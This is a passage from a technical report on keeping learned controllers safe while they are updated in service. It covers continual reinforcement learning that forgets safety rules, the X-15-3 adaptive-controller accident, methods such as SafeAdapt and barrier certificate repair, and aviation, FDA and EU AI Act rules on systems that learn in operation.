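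$L_{\text{new}}$ is the training loss on the new task, and $\theta_i^*$ is the value of parameter $i$ after training on an earlier task. The weight $F_i$ measures how strongly that parameter influenced the policy's choices on the earlier task, so changing a more influential parameter raises the total loss more. $\lambda$ sets how much preserving the old tasks counts relative to learning the new one.

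Coursey and colleagues proposed two methods based on EWC. Safe EWC subtracts five times the cost from the reward, so that the network also protects safe behaviour. Cost-Fisher EWC does not change the reward, but it gives less protection to parameters that were important when the cost was high.

Safe EWC worked well on the cheetah. Its total cost was 393, compared with 496 for CPO and 7,368 for ordinary PPO. When a task returned, Safe EWC had lost 18% of what it had gained by learning that task, compared with 59% for CPO. Cost-Fisher EWC, which makes unsafe behaviour easier to forget, had a total cost of 6,294, hardly better than plain EWC's 6,423.

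Safety and success conflicted more for the robot arm. The table leaves out experience replay, the eighth algorithm, which ran out of memory.

| Algorithm | Type | Success rate | Total cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | ordinary | 89% | 112,210 |
| PPO with EWC | continual | 88% | 130,253 |
| CPO | safe | 85% | 68,818 |
| Cost-Fisher EWC | new | 79% | 126,259 |
| Safe EWC | new | 14% | 25,014 |
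| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | safe | 12% | 55,758 |
| The same with a PID-controlled multiplier | safe | 1% | 18,057 |

Safe EWC, the safer of the two new methods, succeeded 14% of the time, compared with 85% for CPO. Only one algorithm had a lower cost than Safe EWC, and it almost never completed a task. Part of this safety may come from inactivity, because an arm that seldom reaches the button has fewer chances to disturb the mug. Costs varied so much between runs and tasks that the algorithms' exact ranking by cost is uncertain, but the gap in success rates is too large to be noise.

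CPO's violations jumped when the arm switched from the tap to the button, although the rule about the mug had not changed. They jumped again when the button task returned later in the sequence, even though CPO had already learned to avoid the mug in that task. Safe EWC avoided these jumps, but in the training curves for the running robots, every method compared broke the speed limit more often at the start of a new task.

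These results show that a controller can forget a safety rule, but they do not show that freezing it would be safer, because none of the eight algorithms was a frozen controller. In the running tasks, a robot that stumbled under a frozen policy after losing its legs would rarely break a speed limit, so the policy would look safe while failing at the task. The robots also had no safety filter, which might have protected the mug even if the policy forgot the rule.

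The study also used soft constraints, which limit the average cost but allow individual violations. An arm that tips the mug can carry on and could in principle set it upright again, but a controller can't recover from a burst pressure vessel. The task changes were sudden and drastic, and the program signaled each one to the learner. In a real plant, a valve may stick a little more each week without any signal. Slow changes should require less adaptation, but methods such as EWC need a signal when one task ends and another begins. Coursey and colleagues leave hard constraints and unsignaled changes to future work.

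Researchers have the same worry about language models that might keep learning after release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that the same network parameters hold a model's abilities and its safety training, so new learning could overwrite both. Test results from before release would then no longer describe the model in use. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* considers the risk much smaller if developers limit how far the model can drift and store what it learns as readable text.

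### The loss of the X-15-3

Engineers had to choose between fixed and self-adjusting controllers long before deep reinforcement learning. The X-15, an American rocket plane, flew to the edge of space. The same movement of its tail had a strong effect in dense air and almost none near the top of a flight, so a fixed controller could not respond equally well throughout. Two of the three aircraft had fixed settings that the pilot could select. The third, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller, the MH-96.

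The MH-96 adjusted its gain, which is how strongly a controller corrects a given error. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky) describes how the controller measured its own output for oscillation at frequencies that signal instability. It raised the gain when the oscillation was below a threshold and lowered it when the oscillation was above. The aircraft therefore always flew close to the highest gain at which it was still stable.

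Pilots generally rated the X-15-3's handling as equal to or better than the other two aircraft's, especially during re-entry. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) adds that the system did not need accurate advance knowledge of the aircraft's aerodynamics. But it also reports that pilot commands and stray signals could lower the gain at the wrong moment, and that the gain sometimes rose past the stable limit, which made the aircraft's motion diverge.

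On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams piloted the 65th flight of the X-15-3. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, the motor of a scientific experiment, which nobody had tested for high altitude, began to cause electrical disturbances. These affected the controls and instruments, and the aircraft slowly turned sideways. Ground controllers saw signs of trouble but kept telling Adams that he was in good shape.

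About four minutes after launch, the aircraft went into a spin at 230,000 feet and nearly five times the speed of sound. It came out of the spin half a minute later, in an upside-down dive. Seven seconds after that, the MH-96 began to swing the control surfaces back and forth as fast as they could move. The resulting forces broke up the aircraft within 17 seconds, and Adams died.

*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the crash as the only fatal flight accident involving a crewed vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. The controller was one of several causes. Barshi and colleagues trace the accident to the untested motor and to the failure of both the aircraft's design and ground control to warn the pilot. They think the aircraft could very likely have survived if ground control had ended the mission at the first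 clear signs of trouble. But they attribute the final break-up to the oscillations that the adaptive controller produced.

Dydek and colleagues used a simulation to test the controller's part in the loss of control. They represented the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one tail surface, and the simulated MH-96 lost control much as the real one had. A modern adaptive controller with a proof of stability completed the flight. They conclude that such a controller would have made all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights safe. That goes further than their evidence, since they assumed the 80% loss and their model did not reproduce the recovery from the spin. The simulation does suggest that the fault lay in how the MH-96 adapted, not in adaptation in general.

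The MH-96 adjusted a few numbers by a fixed rule. It did not use reinforcement learning and had no neural network that could forget. It still illustrates why a controller that changes itself is hard to test, because its behaviour depended on the gain it had reached as well as on the design that engineers had approved. Even if the 64 earlier flights had been independent trials of a fixed controller, they would only have ruled out a loss rate above about 5% per flight. Engineers also knew that the system could oscillate near its maximum gain, but NASA (2015) reports that they had considered this harmless because they looked at the control system by itself.

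Adams was supposed to switch off the adaptive system when he took direct control of the aircraft's small steering rockets, and Barshi and colleagues think that doing so would probably have prevented the oscillations. He seems to have forgotten while under an extremely heavy workload. An operator who relies on a person to switch off a learning controller when it malfunctions should expect the same lapse, since the controller is most likely to malfunction when other things are also going wrong.

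NASA later chose an adaptive component for its Space Launch System rocket, but gave it a smaller role. A controller with fixed gains provides the basic control, and the adaptive part adjusts that controller's response when the rocket strays too far from its course or begins to oscillate. Engineers kept the algorithm simple enough to analyse with classical measures of stability, then tested it on an F/A-18 jet that flew more than 100 simulated rocket trajectories.

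## Methods and rules for updating a controller in service

Operators of learned controllers can take a middle course like NASA's and let the policy change only in ways that keep at least some of the safety evidence valid.

### Retraining offline and replacing the frozen version

The simplest method leaves a frozen controller in service while engineers train its successor elsewhere. Cursor replaces its Composer model this way every few hours. At a dangerous plant, one cycle could take months:

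1. The frozen version runs the plant, and engineers record its data, including every correction by the safety filter and every takeover by the fallback.
2. They update the simulator with these data and train a copy of the policy. If the data are thin in places, they can make the copy keep the old behaviour there, as Laroche and colleagues do.
3. They freeze the copy and test it on fresh episodes, as well as on every situation in which an earlier version failed.
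4. The copy runs in shadow mode, then goes through each stage of limited authority that the change could affect.
5. It replaces the old version, which stays available in case the new one does badly.

Replacing a controller more often creates more chances to approve an unsafe version. If a plant tests 12 candidates a year, each test needs an error rate of about 0.4% to keep the yearly chance of approving an unsafe one below 5%. The 3 in the rule of three then becomes 5.5, so ruling out more than one failure in 2,500 days takes about 13,700 simulated days without a failure, up from 7,500. A fast simulator can run that many days, but no plant could do so in real operation.

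Engineers should also hold every version to the same fixed limit. If they only require each version to be nearly as safe as the last, small losses in safety add up. After ten replacements that each fail 10% more often than the version before, the controller fails about 2.6 times as often as the original.

The update schedule depends on how fast the machine changes. The car with wearing brakes starts to brake 30 metres from an obstacle at 20 m/s, so it must decelerate by at least 6.7 m/s² to stop in time. If its brakes manage 8 m/s² when new and lose 0.1 m/s² a month, the policy becomes dangerous after 13 months.

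A yearly replacement arrives just in time, but the new version must be safe with the brakes as they will be at the end of its year in service. By then they will slow the car at only 5.6 m/s², so it must start braking 36 metres away. If engineers test the new version only with the brakes in their condition on the day of the replacement, they may approve one that still starts braking at 30 metres and will be unsafe within two months.

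### Certifying a box of network parameters

Much of the effort in this cycle goes into testing every version from scratch. In *SAFEADAPT*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) instead prove once that every policy in a range is safe on the original task, then keep all later training inside that range. Their method, SafeAdapt, has three steps.

The first step is to label the unsafe actions in each state, meaning those with any chance of leading to an unsafe state on the next move. In one test, a Gymnasium exercise called Frozen Lake in which a player crosses a grid of ice with holes, the rule marks every move into a hole. A program then lists every state that has at least one unsafe action, along with the safe actions in that state. Engineers need only a rule that identifies the unsafe actions, not a full model of the system.

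The second step is to find the range. Each parameter $\theta_i$ of the original network gets a margin $\alpha_i$, and together the margins form a box of networks around the original one. The program makes the volume of this box as large as it can while every network inside it still chooses a safe action in every listed state:

$$\max_\alpha \sum_i \log \alpha_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad P(\text{safe actions}\mid s) > \frac{M}{1+M}$$

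for every listed state $s$ and every network in the box. $M$ is the largest number of safe actions in any listed state.

The threshold guarantees that the most likely action is safe. If a state has three safe actions and one unsafe one, and the safe actions have a combined probability above 3/4, then at least one of them is above 1/4 and the unsafe action is below 1/4. The test can reject a safe policy, such as one that gives its only safe action a probability of 25% and each of four unsafe actions 18.75%.

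A box contains infinitely many networks, so the program can't check them one by one. It uses interval bound propagation, which passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If a weight lies between 1.9 and 2.1 and its input is 3, their product lies between 5.7 and 6.3. The output ranges show the worst that any policy in the box could do.

These ranges are often wider than necessary. If a later unit subtracts one copy of that result from another, the true answer is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.6 to 0.6. The excess grows with the depth of the network, so the box for a deep network may be too small for it to learn anything useful.

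In the third step, the controller trains on its new task with an ordinary algorithm such as PPO. After each update, the program moves any parameter that has left the box back to the nearest edge. If the box allows a weight between 0.47 and 0.53 and an update raises it to 0.56, the program sets it to 0.53. Every version of the policy, including those in the middle of training, is therefore safe on the original task.

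### SafeAdapt compared with elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to important parameters but does not prevent them, so a large enough reward on the new task can outweigh the penalty. SafeAdapt keeps every parameter inside its box, however large the reward is.

Anisimov and colleagues trained ten policies with each method on one 4-by-4 layout of Frozen Lake, then on another with the holes in different places. The table shows how the retrained policies performed on the first layout.

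| Method used for retraining | Dangerous squares with a safe choice | Policies that avoided the holes | Policies that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without restrictions | 88% | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| PPO with EWC | 94% | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

With EWC, four of the ten policies fell into a hole although they chose safely in 94% of the dangerous squares on average, because one bad choice along the route is enough. All three methods reached the goal every time on the new layout, so SafeAdapt's restriction did not lower its success rate there. On larger grids, SafeAdapt's policies stayed safe on the old layout, but on the 8-by-8 grid they did slightly worse than the others on the new layout.

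In the second test, Poisoned Apple, the player collects good apples and avoids poisoned ones. This test was harder in one respect, because the policy receives no signal identifying the layout, as it does in Frozen Lake. None of the retrained policies took a poisoned apple on the old layout, but those retrained with unrestricted PPO or with EWC would have chosen wrongly in about 7% of the dangerous states. An ordinary test of complete episodes would not have revealed these errors, because the policies happened not to visit those states.

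All three methods lost about half of their reward on the old apple layout. SafeAdapt preserves safety on the original task but not skill, and the box may not contain a policy that can do the new task.

### What the box does not cover

The proof requires a finite list of states, and Anisimov and colleagues leave continuous states to future work. A controller with ten sensors, with each sensor's readings divided into ten ranges, has 10 billion states. The controller must also always take its most likely action, since a policy that samples its actions could still pick an unsafe one.

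Another condition is that every dangerous state has at least one safe action. This holds on a frozen lake, where the player can always step away from a hole. It fails for a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. Engineers would have to label that state, and every other state from which a crash is unavoidable, as unsafe in advance. Finding those states is the same problem as finding a control invariant set for a safety filter. Anisimov and colleagues suggest taking the labels from a shield, which would solve the problem wherever engineers can compute one.

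SafeAdapt's most serious limit for a controller in service is that its proof covers only the original task. On the second frozen lake, the controller has to learn where the new holes are, and nothing in the method stops it from falling into them while it learns. If a machine wears, an action labelled "safe" may become dangerous, and the box will still allow it. SafeAdapt therefore does not help a car whose brakes are wearing out, but it suits a plant that changes its product while the dangers stay the same, such as a paper mill that switches to heavier paper.

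SafeAdapt also doesn't remove the need to renew most of the other evidence. For example, a plant would have to repeat its test of 7,500 simulated days, because that test covers failures that nobody thought to label, and a new policy in the box could have more of them than the old one.

### Repairing a safety certificate after deployment

*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how to restore a proof of safety when an obstacle appears after deployment. Its main example is a mine or an inspection site, where most of the surroundings stay the same and the occasional new obstacle does not move.

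The original proof is a barrier certificate, a function $B(x)$ of the machine's state. It resembles the control barrier function in the braking example but has the opposite sign. For a controller with policy $\pi$ and a machine whose next state is $f(x,\pi(x))$, it must satisfy three conditions:

- $B(x)\le 0$ in every starting state;
- $B(x)>0$ in every unsafe state;
- $B(f(x,\pi(x))) \le \lambda B(x)$ in every other state, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1.

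The value of $B$ starts at or below zero, and the third condition keeps it there, so the machine never reaches an unsafe state. A new obstacle invalidates the proof, because $B$ may be below zero where the obstacle stands and the policy may steer into it.

Lv and colleagues leave the certificate and the policy alone wherever nothing has changed. They draw a box around the obstacle with some space on each side. In one dimension, an obstacle between 2 and 3 with a margin of 1 gives a repair region from 1 to 4. Inside this region, the program looks for a new certificate in up to three stages:

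1. It keeps the policy and adjusts only the certificate, reusing what the old certificate's neural network has learned. This is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly.
2. If that fails, it adjusts the policy and the certificate together.
3. If that fails too, it retrains both, but only for the repair region.

The two certificates must also be compatible at the region's border. Suppose $B$ can be as low as −0.5 just before the machine enters the region, and $\lambda=0.9$. The new certificate must then be at most −0.45 wherever the machine can enter. The program can multiply the new certificate by a positive constant to meet this condition. But a larger constant makes the corresponding condition harder to meet where the machine leaves the region, so there may be no constant that satisfies both. The program computes the states through which the machine can enter and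 leave, and accepts the repair only if both conditions hold.

In tests on four simulated systems with five new obstacles, the repair always succeeded and took tens of seconds on average. Retraining from scratch failed in most cases, and when it worked, it took 17.3 times as long. The repaired policies collected 16.2% less reward than the original ones, which had no obstacle to avoid.

A shield could instead block each approach to the obstacle. Lv and colleagues accept that a shield is better for obstacles that soon disappear, but argue that one permanent repair to the controller is better for a machine that passes the same rockfall every day. The machine must still be kept safe during the repair, since a car at 20 metres per second travels 600 metres in 30 seconds. A shield or a fallback controller could do this.

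The repair also relies on sensors to detect the obstacle and on an accurate model of how the machine moves. Worn brakes change $f$, which can invalidate the third condition everywhere, and a local repair cannot fix that.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar states

SafeAdapt and certificate repair both need a formal description of the danger. Without one, the controller can ask someone who knows what to do. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies when asking is enough to avoid a disaster.

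In their model, every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe on that step. The overall chance of avoiding it is the product of these probabilities, so errors that look small in an average can be fatal. A controller that takes a 1% risk 1,000 times has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe. The controller never observes these probabilities and learns only by asking a mentor, who shows it the right action for the current state.

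The controller has to be able to apply what it learns in one state to similar states. Plaut and colleagues assume that if the mentor's action is right in one state, using it in another adds a risk of at most $L$ times the distance between the two states, where $L$ is a constant.

They first prove that if the mentor's behaviour can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm must either keep asking for help on a fixed share of steps forever or, in the worst case, cause a catastrophe almost certainly. They also prove that an algorithm can do better if the mentor's rule belongs to a class that a program could learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are recoverable. As the number of steps grows, the share on which this algorithm asks for help shrinks toward zero, and so does the gap between its chance of avoiding catastrophe and the mentor's.

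The algorithm combines an ordinary learning method with a check for unfamiliar states. The learning method keeps a score for each rule the mentor might be following, updates the scores by occasionally questioning the mentor, and proposes an action. If the mentor has never chosen that action in a nearby state, the controller asks the mentor before acting.

The learning method limits the number of mistakes, and the check keeps the risk from each one small. Suppose the controller makes 1,000 mistakes over its lifetime, but each is close enough to a known case to add at most a one-in-a-million risk of disaster. Together they add a risk of at most 0.1%. Without the check, just one of those mistakes could make disaster certain.

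The number of questions can still be very large. If "nearby" means within a tenth of each sensor's range, covering every combination of readings takes about 1,000 known cases with three sensors and about 10 billion with ten. A real machine visits only a small part of that space, so it may need far fewer cases, but the theorem's guarantee is weak for machines with many sensors.

The mentor must also be available and answer in time, which rules out a human mentor for a fusion controller. A fallback controller could be the mentor instead. This would resemble Simplex, except that the fallback would take over in unfamiliar states instead of dangerous ones. But the guarantee is only relative to the mentor, so it would ensure no more safety than the fallback provides.

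The theorem also assumes that the mentor's rule is fixed. If a driver with new brakes learned to brake later, that recorded answer still applies after the brakes wear, unless the sensor readings that define the state include brake wear.

### Aviation rules

European aviation guidance is the strictest of the rules considered here. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper's guidelines cover only models that are "frozen" at approval, meaning that they do not learn in operation. The guidelines also exclude reinforcement learning, so a controller trained that way falls outside them even if it is frozen. Only the opening analysis of safety, security and ethics applies to all types of learning.

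The concept paper is guidance for companies that want early approval, and EASA has not yet turned it into binding rules. The paper also limits how much can depend on a learned component. Aviation software has assurance levels from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down through D, where the effects would be minor. For supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples with known answers, EASA will initially accept no components at levels A or B. For unsupervised learning, in which the examples come without answers, it will accept only components at level D.

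Even a frozen model needs new evidence when its surroundings change. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, compares the European and American approaches from the viewpoint of three aerospace companies. It explains that under EASA's guidance, engineers who change the computer that runs the model must determine which safety objectives to assess again. Companies must also record the data and training steps behind each version. They can retrain and replace a frozen model under this system as long as each version goes through the necessary assessment.

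In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first formal proposal for AI rules, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning for later. Comments closed in March 2026. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that EASA had yet to respond to them and that a second proposal would apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

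EASA may soon close the gap in its guidance on reinforcement learning. It published a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026, according to its paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). The announcement (EASA, 2026) lists reinforcement learning and systems that operate with no person present among the additions, but does not mention learning in operation. EASA invited comments until 12 August. European rules on controllers trained by reinforcement learning are still unsettled, and EASA has not finalised a route to approval for one that keeps learning.

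The US Federal Aviation Administration has reached a similar position, but by working from individual applications instead of writing general guidance first. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how it separates "learned" AI, which does not change after deployment, from "learning" AI, which does, and will approve only learned AI at first. One of the first applications was a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so a bad recommendation does little harm.

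### Medical devices

Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has let the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application for each one.

The FDA explains what it expects in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which it finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

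- a description of the specific changes the maker intends to make;
- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, with pass marks set in advance;
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, including how several changes might interact.

For an insulin pump, an update plan might let the maker retrain the dosing policy twice a year but not raise the maximum dose. The maker could release a new version only if, in a fixed set of simulated patients, it caused no more episodes of dangerously low blood sugar than the version the FDA approved. A change outside the plan may need a new application, and the device's intended use must stay the same.

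The guidance covers both automatic software changes and those that people introduce, and it allows versions to differ between hospitals or patients. A pump could in principle adapt to its wearer, but the maker would first have to show that the method of adaptation is safe. A plan that allowed any change that improves the reward would be far too vague.

The law also guards against gradual drift. A maker can often get a device cleared by showing that it is equivalent to an older one. If the older device has a change control plan, the maker must compare the new device with the version from before any changes under that plan.

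Such a plan could include a limit like SafeAdapt's box, because engineers can state it exactly and a program can enforce it. But blood sugar varies continuously and responds to a dose over hours, so SafeAdapt's current proof would not cover an insulin pump. The pump's maker would have to test each version or use a separate filter that limits the dose.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act also permits bounded updates. The provider of a high-risk system must normally repeat its conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the Act's requirements, after any "substantial modification". Under Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn in service do not count as substantial if the provider had determined them by the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

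Article 15 also requires the provider to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. A cooling controller could create such a loop if it wrongly rated one chiller as inefficient and stopped using it, because it would then collect no data that could correct the mistake.

The exception resembles the FDA's plans but sometimes involves less outside control. For safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, which the Act classes as high-risk, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so no regulator has to approve the planned changes beforehand. The Act sets no numerical limit on how much a policy may change. An operator who wants one has to set it, for example as a maximum failure probability for every version.

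Aircraft and cars have their own safety laws, and most of the Act does not apply to them directly. Future aviation rules must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including the one on feedback loops. The exception for planned changes is in a different part of the Act, so EASA does not have to adopt it.

None of these provisions is binding yet, because the EU postponed them in 2026. Matheson's *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for safety components of products covered by their own EU safety laws. Parliament approved the change on 16 June, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval on 29 June. The amendments also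 exclude machinery, so the maker of a factory robot should check the EU's separate machinery rules before planning updates under the Act.
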